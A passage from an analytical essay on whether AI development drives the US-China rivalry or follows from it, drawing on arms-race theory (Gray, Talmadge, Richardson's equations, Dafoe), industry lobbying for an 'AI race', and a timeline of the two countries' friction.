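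Gray mainly attacked the theory that each new American weapon provoked a Soviet response. He noted that the Soviet armed forces followed the Soviet economy's five-year planning cycle and paid more attention to the overall American defence effort than to particular weapons. Around 1970, opponents of Safeguard, an American missile defence system, warned that it would make Moscow build forces to defeat it. A 1972 treaty effectively stopped Safeguard, but Moscow deployed forces well suited to defeating it anyway. Payne quotes a similar complaint made in 1979 by Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build."

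This is good evidence against a simple cycle of weapon and counter-weapon. It is weaker evidence that hostility drove the build-up, because Gray attributed much of the Soviet effort to inertia and bureaucratic politics. A ministry that builds missiles to meet a plan is responding to neither American hostility nor American weapons. Gray also accepted that large changes in American military spending eventually affected Soviet spending, so each side did influence the other at that level.

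If AI worked the same way, Beijing's effort should follow its own plans and its overall relations with Washington more closely than the release of any American model. To check this, researchers would have to measure hostility separately from AI programmes. If arming is the only evidence that two states are hostile, nothing could disprove the claim that hostility makes them arm.

Gray's argument still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, credits *House of Cards* with refuting mistaken ideas about arms control. But the institute published Gray's 1982 paper and Payne co-founded it, so its praise is hardly independent.

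### Talmadge on escalation in war

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge examines the causal role of technology more directly, though on a narrower question. Talmadge asks whether new technologies make wars escalate or only help leaders who already have political or strategic reasons to escalate. Such leaders might even seek out new technology for that purpose.

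Talmadge's framework distinguishes intentional from inadvertent escalation. Intentional escalation can be vertical, meaning the fighting intensifies, or horizontal, meaning it spreads to new fronts. Technology is more likely to be the cause when escalation is inadvertent, because a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first can push a nervous government towards a war it did not want.

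The article tests these ideas on three Cold War cases, which Grauer (2020) summarizes in *Article Review 137*: nuclear weapons, precision targeting, and technology for attacking command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their forces. In the nuclear case, NATO adopted a strategy in 1954 known as MC 48, which threatened massive nuclear retaliation although the technology to carry out the threat was still rudimentary. According to South Asian Voices, policymakers grew more cautious about escalation as the technology improved and the strategy became more practical. If technology had been driving the threats, they should have become bolder.

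Across the cases, technology by itself rarely gave leaders a reason to escalate. More often it sped up pressures that came from separate political and military decisions. The article therefore calls technology "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". Nuclear escalation, for example, requires nuclear weapons, but having them does not make a state use them. In a talk on the same project, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge added that where technology did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually arranged this on purpose.

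Talmadge studied states that were already fighting or planning to fight. The research therefore starts from existing hostility and could hardly have found that technology made the states rivals. It is still relevant here as a warning against assuming that a dangerous technology must be the main cause of dangerous behaviour.

Evidence about peacetime is less reassuring. Grauer distinguishes wartime stability, the subject of Talmadge's article, from peacetime stability, in which states have no incentive to start an arms race. Peacetime stability has more to do with how a rivalry begins. According to Grauer, Michael Horowitz expected AI and autonomous weapons to do little harm to peacetime stability in the short term, but was less sure about the long term. Horowitz also warned that states' fear of progress they cannot see in other states could lead to a race.

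It is also uncertain how well Cold War lessons apply elsewhere. An article in South Asian Voices finds support for Talmadge in the Kargil conflict, which began soon after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Pakistan used an old operational plan, and its aims in Kashmir predated its bomb. But the article also suggests that technology may have a more independent effect in South Asia, where the two sides share a disputed border and the weaker one has more reason to fear a first strike. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Harold Trinkunas of Stanford University warned that assumptions about deterrence drawn from the Soviet-American contest no longer hold, because more states have nuclear weapons and AI is more widely available.

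Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) comes closer to the question of how rivalries develop. Blagden argues that states compete for political reasons, such as security, status or territory, and that technology and geography then affect whether an attack looks feasible. Technology is again an intervening variable, and Blagden leaves aside the causes of the original competition. But his definition of conflict includes cold wars as well as shooting wars, so technology could help determine whether two competitors settle into a lasting hostile standoff or a milder contest. Technology would then count as a driver of rivalry, even though politics came first.

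### Who paid for AI?

The strongest evidence against the view that rivalry drives AI is that commercial demand paid for much of its development. In a 2016 speech quoted in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* (Sechser, Narang and Talmadge), Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said that almost all the technology of future importance was coming from the commercial sector. The chips that train large models descend from graphics processors for video games. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on machine translation. Companies had good reasons to fund such work even without rivalry between the United States and China.

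These commercial origins also make it easier for AI to cause rivalry rather than only result from it. A breakthrough intended for shoppers or office workers can change the military balance between governments that did nothing to bring it about. Work had a similar worry, saying that because the technology was commercial and global, any competitor could obtain it and quickly imitate even the most powerful state. Defenders of the politics-first view can answer that France and Japan have access to the same technology, but Work was worried about adversaries.

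Their main reply is that rivalry explains the direction and urgency of AI development, even if it does not explain AI's invention. The evidence on direction is fairly strong. Work was a leading advocate of the Obama administration's Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use advanced technology to gain an edge over adversaries without matching their numbers of tanks and planes. He said the United States had done this twice in the Cold War, when Soviet-led forces greatly outnumbered its own. In the 2010s companies supplied much of the new technology, and the Pentagon looked for military uses with its rivals in mind. Great-power rivalry may well have produced software that picks out targets for an army, but it did not produce translation apps.

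Rivalry does less to explain the urgency. OpenAI and Google would compete for customers even if the United States and China were allies, and this alone might make them hurry. Showing that rivalry adds to the urgency would require evidence that companies or governments are moving faster than the market would push them. A company that wants public money or lighter rules has its own reasons to tell the government that the United States must hurry to beat China. Rivalry can also slow AI down. American chip controls are meant to hold back Chinese developers, but they also make American chipmakers lose sales that could have paid for more research.

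## The case that companies and officials drive both

Another explanation is that AI and the rivalry have both grown because companies and officials gain from them. Companies want money and light regulation, and government agencies want budgets and missions. The claim that the United States is racing China helps them get these.

A small group with a lot at stake can have great influence on foreign policy. If a weapons programme earns one company hundreds of millions of dollars and costs each taxpayer a dollar or two, only the company will hire lobbyists. The company may also know more about the technology than the politicians it lobbies. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Jack Snyder, compare today's technology lobby to earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. They accept that some promoters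 of the AI race probably believe in it.

### How talk of a race spread

The fullest history of the idea is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. An article based on it, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, draws on newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and interviews.

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

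Companies also cited Chinese competition to resist regulation. In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Military suppliers made a similar argument for spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended that the Pentagon increase its AI spending fivefold. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

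Schmidt and Wang later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, so two of its three authors came from the industry. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion. These interests are a good reason to check the arguments carefully, but don't make them wrong.

Other promoters, including several officials under President Biden, were motivated not by profit but by the fear that whichever country built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. According to Transformer, some of the officials' thinking came from CSET and RAND, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. That foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.

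By 2025 very different groups were using the idea of a race, as the article's examples show.

| Who | What they wanted in order to beat China |
|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | The defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests |
| OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data |
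| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell its chips abroad |

Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first, while Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

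### A fiction about superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and means to use it to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts these companies' pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

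Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Americans have misunderstood what China is competing for, the two countries may still be rivals in AI. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. A government can want its companies to lead the world in AI, and want to stay ahead of the United States, without trying to build superintelligence first.

### The race as an argument against regulation

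Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to mean the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI argued that state laws could weaken national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters had warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has found companies and security officials using the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules.

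Abiri asks whether deregulation would help win the race, not whether the race is real. He says the answer depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that safety rules cause serious delays, and that being first brings more security than hasty development takes away. On the first, he cites a ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots' answers, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Private AI investment in 2024 was more than ten times as high in the United States as in China.

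That is good evidence that ordinary commercial leads are short, but weaker evidence about a lead in AI that can improve itself, where Aschenbrenner thought a few months might be decisive. Still, an argument for racing to superintelligence does not justify every exemption a company might want. A rule on facial recognition, for instance, would probably have little effect on who builds superintelligence first.

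### The executive order of May 2026

One example of how this can work is a planned executive order that would have set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release. Officials had become more worried about cyberattacks after Anthropic released its Mythos model, which the company said could find weaknesses in software. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a New York Times report that developers would have handed over models 14 to 90 days before release.

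On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, spoke with Trump between that night and the following morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

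The news site Semafor reported that the three men had pushed for the delay, according to The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026). Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the delay was because several chief executives could not attend, and both accounts may be right.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The lobbying may therefore have delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the review, but it did not stop the order. Several of the leading developers had been ready to attend the original signing, so the industry was not united against the order.

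The episode is better evidence that rivalry influences AI policy than that lobbyists created the rivalry. If Trump had not cared about staying ahead of China, the argument would have done little to change his mind.

### Is there a Chinese equivalent?

American lobbying could explain at most one side of the hostility. To explain both, scholars would also need to find Chinese ministries, local governments, state investment funds or companies that benefit from the contest and help keep it going. This is hard to study because, as Abiri notes, Beijing's internal debates are closed to outsiders, so scholars have to infer motives from public statements and changes between drafts of rules.

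One such change came in 2023, when Beijing dropped a proposed requirement that companies obtain a general licence before offering generative AI. The final regulation kept security assessments and strict political limits on content. Abiri sees a willingness to relax rules for the sake of the race, similar to that in the United States but narrower. The change shows that Beijing wanted to help its AI industry, but not that the industry had persuaded Beijing to fear the United States.

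Some Chinese organisations have an interest in continued hostility. Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia cannot sell to China. State funds that invest in domestic chips can cite American export controls when they ask for more money, and local governments can use national self-reliance to justify subsidies. Chinese AI developers have more reason to want calmer relations, because they would like to buy the best chips available.

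It is hard to tell whether such groups influence the leadership or follow it. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height" of competition between major powers. An American scientist who wrote this might be lobbying for research money, but Gao may have been repeating the official view, since *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper and Xi had used similar language seven years earlier.

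Talk of an AI race in one country may also help those who promote the race in the other. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### Invented or exploited?

Lobbying shows that a story is useful to the people telling it, but the story may still be true. Companies that sell burglar alarms benefit from talk about burglary, even though burglary is a real problem. Lobbyists might have invented the US-China rivalry in AI, or they might be exploiting a rivalry that began for other reasons.

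The order of events mostly suggests exploitation. Robert Work and other Pentagon officials were already looking for ways to use AI against China and Russia by 2016. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it has since dropped. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper was urging technology companies to work with the armed forces. Officials were trying to win over a reluctant company. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, also attributes the idea of an AI cold war largely to state actors and pundits.

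Officials might still have exaggerated the threat to get bigger budgets. If they had, they would probably have sounded calmer in private than in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who recalled that Biden's senior officials were instead unusually blunt in private about keeping China from winning. The officials seem to have believed what they said, although advisers with their own interests may have helped persuade them.

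Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly tied advanced computing to national security in the autumn of 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this as preparation for two years of restrictions on Chinese firms. Those restrictions hurt some of the largest American companies. In 2025 Nvidia expected new controls to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter, and it lobbied against them. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls. If American companies had been directing China policy, the government would probably have protected those sales from the start.

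Comparing politicians would provide better evidence. If AI companies invented the rivalry, members of Congress who receive a lot of their money should be more hostile to China than otherwise similar colleagues who do not, and hostility should have risen first over AI-related issues. If the companies are exploiting an older rivalry, politicians with no ties to the industry should be about as hostile, including over issues such as Taiwan's status. Internal company documents would also help, especially if they showed executives privately dismissing a threat they described to Congress as urgent.

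Companies that did not start a rivalry can still make it worse. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, accused lawmakers like Sanders of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Attacks like this make it riskier for politicians to support cooperation. However, a few such cases cannot show that the rivalry would be clearly weaker without the companies.

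In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk changed their position and asked AI companies to slow down, but Trump refused two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump saw AI as a contest with China, and he and his allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). If the race had existed only because these companies promoted it, Trump should have found it easier to drop once they asked for a slowdown. This is only a partial test, because other companies had not changed their position. A month earlier, Zuckerberg was still calling for measures to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. An idea that companies have promoted for nine years may also survive for some time without their support.

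## The case that AI and rivalry drive each other

AI could worsen a rivalry that began for other reasons, and the worse rivalry could then speed up AI development. If so, each is partly a cause of the other, and there is little point in looking for a single driver. In *National security impact*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Manning (2020) likewise describes the security dilemma as pushing states to develop new technology, which then raises the stakes of a confrontation.

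### The links in the loop

Suppose an American company builds a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software. Chinese officials cannot tell whether American spies already use it, so they assume that they do. They give their own developers more money and limit what they may publish. The money speeds up the next Chinese advance. The limits leave American officials knowing less about what China can do, so they respond with more money, more secrecy and new restrictions on trade. Relations are now worse, so the next advance on either side causes more alarm than the last one.

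The evidence for these links is uneven. American policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, is a fairly clear example of fear leading to weapons. In 2023 Cantafio Apitz and Marijan found no sign that the United States had any, but noted that Washington had indicated it would probably develop them if its competitors did. American officials had also claimed that Chinese manufacturers were advertising such weapons. If two governments both have a policy of matching each other's weapons, one mistaken report could start them both building.

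Hostility can also spread from technology to other disputes. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke Chinese countermeasures. It forecasts that a cornered China would then look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait.

The weakest link is probably from government fear to the next advance in AI. Companies pay for most of the research and would continue without a rivalry. Secrecy also makes research less efficient, because scientists cannot build on work they cannot read, so a frightened government might spend more and get less for each dollar. The link should be stronger for military AI, where governments are the main customers.

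A feedback loop with a weak link may have little effect. If a shock loses half its force at each of three steps, only an eighth of it comes back. All the repeated passes together would add only about 14 percent to the original shock. Anyone who thinks the loop explains the US-China rivalry has to show that much more than an eighth comes back.

### How belief in a race can start one

Two states can end up in a race because one wrongly expects the other to race, much as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. In the two-state game described earlier, with a prize of 2 for racing alone, both states do best if both hold back. Suppose State 1 wrongly thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that State 2 will hold back. Restraint is then worth 1.2 to State 1 on average (0.4 × 3), while racing is worth 1.4 (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1). State 1 therefore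 races, and State 2 sees this and races too, as State 1 thought likely.

This can happen only if the prize is moderate. With a prize of 5, both states race whatever they expect of each other. But if State 1 thinks the prize is 5 when it is really 2, it will still race. Even if State 2 knows the true figure, it now gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races as well. A government that overestimates what AI can do may therefore draw a better-informed government into a race.

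Foreign Affairs reports that people in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms increasingly see technology as a winner-take-all contest, and that this anxiety contributes to industrial policy and billions of dollars in investment. It adds that none of them has a clear idea of what winning would mean. This is consistent with a self-fulfilling race, but it does not show that the belief came before the competition.

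Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right that Americans invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, but if the race is self-fulfilling, the story could still come true. The companies and officials who promote it would then have helped start a real race. Showing that the story was originally false might not end the race, because each state would still need a reason to expect the other to stop.

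### Three sources of an arms build-up

States also build weapons for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs about a rival. *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (Buzan and Herring, 1998) relates two models of arms build-ups. In one, states react to a rival. In the other, build-ups result from domestic structure, such as the ministries, armed forces, laboratories and companies whose budgets depend on new weapons. The book reworks Buzan's 1987 book and tries to avoid its technological determinism. The momentum of technology may still be a third source. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) cites a long list of explanations by the peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch, including "technological imperatives". If research keeps improving what engineers can build, an army may have to modernise just to stay as useful as it was.

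Some scholars think reaction to rivals matters much less than domestic structure. Dieter Senghaas, another peace researcher whom Smith quotes, called the idea of action and reaction "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". He thought domestic needs mostly drive armaments policy. Gray's finding that the Soviet armed forces followed a five-year planning cycle is consistent with this view.

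In the feedback view, the three sources are parts of one process. For example, software that companies developed for sorting photographs makes it possible to build a drone that can recognise vehicles. An air force office that wants a larger programme asks for money to build the drone. A rival sees it and builds one too. The office then protects its budget by citing the rival's drone in its next request.

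On this account, the importance of each source can change over time. At first, neither side is reacting to the other, and the office's ambitions may explain most of the programme. Ten years later, the programme might be impossible to cancel because the rival has one.

### Why technology seems to be in charge

New inventions spread even to societies that would prefer to do without them, which can look like technological determinism. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, attributed this spread to military and economic competition in 2015, and again in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Historians opposed to determinism had said that technology does not force people to do anything and "merely opens the door". Dafoe replied that competition "forces us through".

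The mechanism is a kind of natural selection. Groups can ignore a new technology as long as everyone else does. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to the group that did. People make every decision, but even if nobody wants the result, the societies that remain after a long period are the ones that adopted the powerful technology.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, its rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went largely without guns for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to come back with more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan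 had been free to choose this path because the sea protected it, and that a country on the plains of Asia with armed neighbours could not have fallen so far behind.

Technology therefore seems to determine countries' choices only where competition is strong. Wiblin doubted that modern Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, chooses its housing policy out of fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly, but said fear of falling behind an adversary can still lead a country to reform.

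Great powers rarely disappear because they adopted a technology late, so selection now works mostly through anticipation. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building aeroplanes to see which ones crash. Governments similarly use war games and intelligence reports to imagine defeat and change course before it happens. This makes the mechanism harder to check, and Dafoe concedes that someone could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of military greatness alone. A government that wrongly anticipates a threat will also adopt technology it does not need, which can start a self-fulfilling race.

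The mechanism implies that Washington and Beijing are less free to go slowly on AI than two friendly governments would be. But nuclear weapons may now protect a great power somewhat as the sea protected Japan. A state with a secure second-strike force could fall well behind in AI without risking conquest, unless AI made that force vulnerable. Competition in Dafoe's sense is also broader than rivalry, because it includes competition for trade and investment. Friendly countries may adopt AI quickly for economic reasons, so fast adoption alone is not a sign of hostility.

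### Richardson's equation for two identical states

In Dafoe's account, technology and competition have much larger effects together than either has alone. The same thing happens in a simple model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began trying to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. For each of two states,

change in arms = k × rival's arms − a × own arms + g.

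Here k is reactivity, or how strongly a state responds to its rival's arms. The term a is the burden of cost, which holds the build-up back, and g is grievance, the hostility that would exist even if neither side had weapons. *Arms* could mean military spending, warships or, here, the size of an AI programme.

Suppose the two states are identical, with illustrative values of a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10. If each state starts with nothing and adjusts once a year, it has 10 units after one year, 15 after two and 17.5 after three. Each then rises towards 20, where the change is 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. In general, the resting level is g / (a − k), as long as k is smaller than a.

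Let k stand for the effect of technology, since a weapon that might give a decisive advantage makes each state respond more strongly to the other's progress. Let g stand for political hostility.

| | k | g | Resting level of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Hostility doubles | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Technology makes states more reactive | 0.8 | 10 | 50 |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 20 | 100 |
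| Reactivity reaches the burden of cost | 1 or more | 10 | None; arms keep growing |

Suppose that a doubling of hostility alone adds 20 units to a rivalry, a change in technology alone adds 30, and the two together add 80. If hostility doubles first, it adds 20 and technology then adds 60. If technology changes first, it adds 30 and hostility then adds 50. Technology's share of the increase is therefore either three quarters or three eighths, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. When causes multiply each other's effects in this way, there may be no answer to what percentage of the US-China rivalry is due to AI.

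Each cause can still be changed separately. Bringing hostility back to 10 cuts the level from 100 to 50, and bringing reactivity back to 0.5 instead cuts it from 100 to 40. Either change would be a large improvement, regardless of which cause rose first.

The equation treats grievance as fixed, whereas the feedback view holds that a rival's progress increases it. If each unit of the rival's arms adds 0.3 to grievance, which starts at 10, the change in arms becomes 0.5 × rival's arms − own arms + 10 + 0.3 × rival's arms. This is the same as raising k from 0.5 to 0.8, and each state's arms settle at 50 instead of 20. Resentment of the rival's programme therefore has the same effect on the build-up as a more threatening technology would.

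This also means that k is partly political. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k as a measure of mutual fear, and fear depends on who owns the weapons as well as what the weapons can do. Britain's k towards the United States presumably stays close to zero, however good American AI becomes. Using k for technology and g for politics is a simplification that works only for two states that already distrust each other.

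If technology makes k large enough, states can race without any grievance. With k = 1.2 and g = 0, any arms set off endless growth, which is close to the view that AI drives rivalry. But Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, noted that g can be negative, meaning that the states are content with their relations. With the same technology and goodwill, states may then race or disarm, depending on how many arms they already have. If k = 1.2 and g = −5, two states with 20 units each will disarm, since the change is 24 − 20 − 5 = −1, while two with 30 each will race, since the change is 36 − 30 − 5 = +1.

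Smith notes that adding a third country can also make a rivalry unstable, even if every pair of the three would be stable alone. With the original numbers, two states settle at 20. If three such states each react to both of the others, each state's total reactivity is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and they never settle. A contest between the United States and China might therefore be stable until Russia joined it.

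Richardson did not think people had to behave like this. He called his treatment a "caricature" and wrote that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The 1951 version also allows for submissiveness, because states build arms partly to overawe their enemies. A state that falls far enough behind may give in, as Aschenbrenner expected China to do. Smith also cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for technologies with increasing returns, where each unit of effort achieves more than the last. AI that speeds up AI research might be such a technology. In that case there may be several resting levels, and an arms control agreement might move both states from a high one to a low one.

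### Is "both" an answer?

One objection is that "AI and rivalry cause each other" is too vague to be wrong, because almost any history of the two countries would fit it. To be worth believing, a feedback view has to predict things that the simpler views do not.

The model should predict the order of events. Suppose State 1, resting at 20 with k = 0.5, adds 8 units one year for purely domestic reasons. The next year, State 2 rises to 24 while State 1 falls back to 20. The year after that, State 1 rises to 22. The disturbance passes back and forth and shrinks each time. If neither state were reacting to the other, State 2 would not have moved. Real governments would take longer, because budgets and laboratories need time, but their moves should still alternate.

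If AI and rivalry drive each other, a shock to either one should affect the other. The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 had nothing to do with AI, so if it caused a rise in AI spending aimed at China, hostility was driving AI. If a company with no government backing made an unexpected AI advance and hostility then rose in areas unrelated to technology, that would suggest AI was driving hostility. The feedback view requires both effects, while the view that rivalry drives AI requires only the first and the view that AI drives rivalry requires only the second.

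The most distinctive prediction is that disturbances fade more slowly when states are more reactive. At k = 0.5, the extra 8 units shrink to 4, then 2, then 1 as they pass between the states. At k = 0.8, they shrink to 6.4, then 5.1, then 4.1, so about half the disturbance remains after three years. If AI has made Washington and Beijing more reactive, a quarrel of a given size should take longer to die down than it did before AI mattered. If quarrels fade as quickly as they used to, AI has probably not strengthened the loop much.

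These tests are hard to carry out. Richardson found that the military spending of the two alliances grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, and took this as support for his model. But as Smith explains, two countries would produce the same curve without reacting to each other if both had growing military industries or both were reacting to a third country.

Smith finds only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind in real military spending. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 showed signs of a steady pattern of action and reaction, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. A new technology may therefore change how two rivals react to each other and make decades of earlier data a poor guide. The record for AI is far shorter. In 1951 Richardson counted only three great arms races and thought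 that was too few for reliable statistics.

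## Which came first between the United States and China?

The United States and China were at odds before modern AI mattered much to either government. In March 2009 Chinese vessels blocked the path of the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. In November 2011 President Barack Obama told the Australian parliament that the United States would play a larger and lasting role in Asia. Many people in Beijing saw this "pivot" as an attempt to contain China. Deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI, took off commercially only after three University of Toronto researchers used it to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in the autumn of 2012.

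| Date | Political friction | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | The *Impeccable* incident; the American turn to Asia | |
| 2012 | China takes control of Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines, an American ally, also claims | The Toronto team's result draws companies into deep learning |
| 2013–2016 | China builds military bases on artificial islands | The AlphaGo program beats Lee Sedol at the board game Go (March 2016) |
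| 2017 | The US National Security Strategy treats China as a rival (December) | China publishes its AI plan (July) |
| 2018 | American tariffs on Chinese goods begin (July) | |
| 2022 | Chinese military exercises around Taiwan (August); American chip controls (October) | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) |
| 2025 | American tariffs on China briefly reach 145 percent (April) | DeepSeek releases its R1 model (January); US AI Action Plan (July) |
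| 2026 | The two presidents discuss AI at summits | The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones |

In the National Security Strategy, the Trump administration accused China and Russia of challenging American power and trying to erode American security and prosperity. It complained about Chinese outposts in the South China Sea and stolen intellectual property, but mentioned AI only briefly. The 2018 tariffs followed an American investigation into how China acquired foreign technology. The quarrel was therefore partly about technology, but little of that concerned AI.

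AI did not start the rivalry between the United States and China. The disputes in 2009 and 2011 were about ships, islands and alliances, and there is little sign that American or Chinese leaders then feared AI that the other side had yet to build. The few people who expected very powerful AI at the time had almost no influence on foreign policy.

### What prompted China's 2017 plan?

American fears of an AI race date from the plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017, so it matters whether AI, the rivalry or something else prompted that plan.

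AI certainly affected the timing. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play Go, a game invented in China. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment". A month after the match, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on its implications for military command. Beijing blocked live coverage when AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017, according to Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017).

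Chinese officers drew conclusions about war from AlphaGo, a company's program for playing the board game Go. This is roughly what one would expect if AI drives rivalry. But the officers would probably have worried less if they had regarded the United States as a friend, just as Sputnik frightened Americans largely because the Soviet Union had launched it.

The Chinese armed forces had also begun reacting to American plans before AlphaGo. According to Ding, they revised their modernisation plans to invest more in AI after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy in 2014. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and some analysts have noticed similarities between these reports and the Chinese plan. Ding thinks American strategy may have partly inspired the plan, but warns that this inference could be "mirror-imaging", or assuming that others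 interpret events as the analyst would. Even if China did borrow from American strategy, it could have done so without hostility, to learn from a successful competitor.

Much of the plan had domestic origins. In May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, Chinese ministries issued a three-year plan for the AI industry. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, shows that they were carrying out a State Council policy from 2015, before the match, and that one of their aims was to find new momentum for economic growth. Ding traces the emphasis on home-grown innovation to a 2006 science plan.

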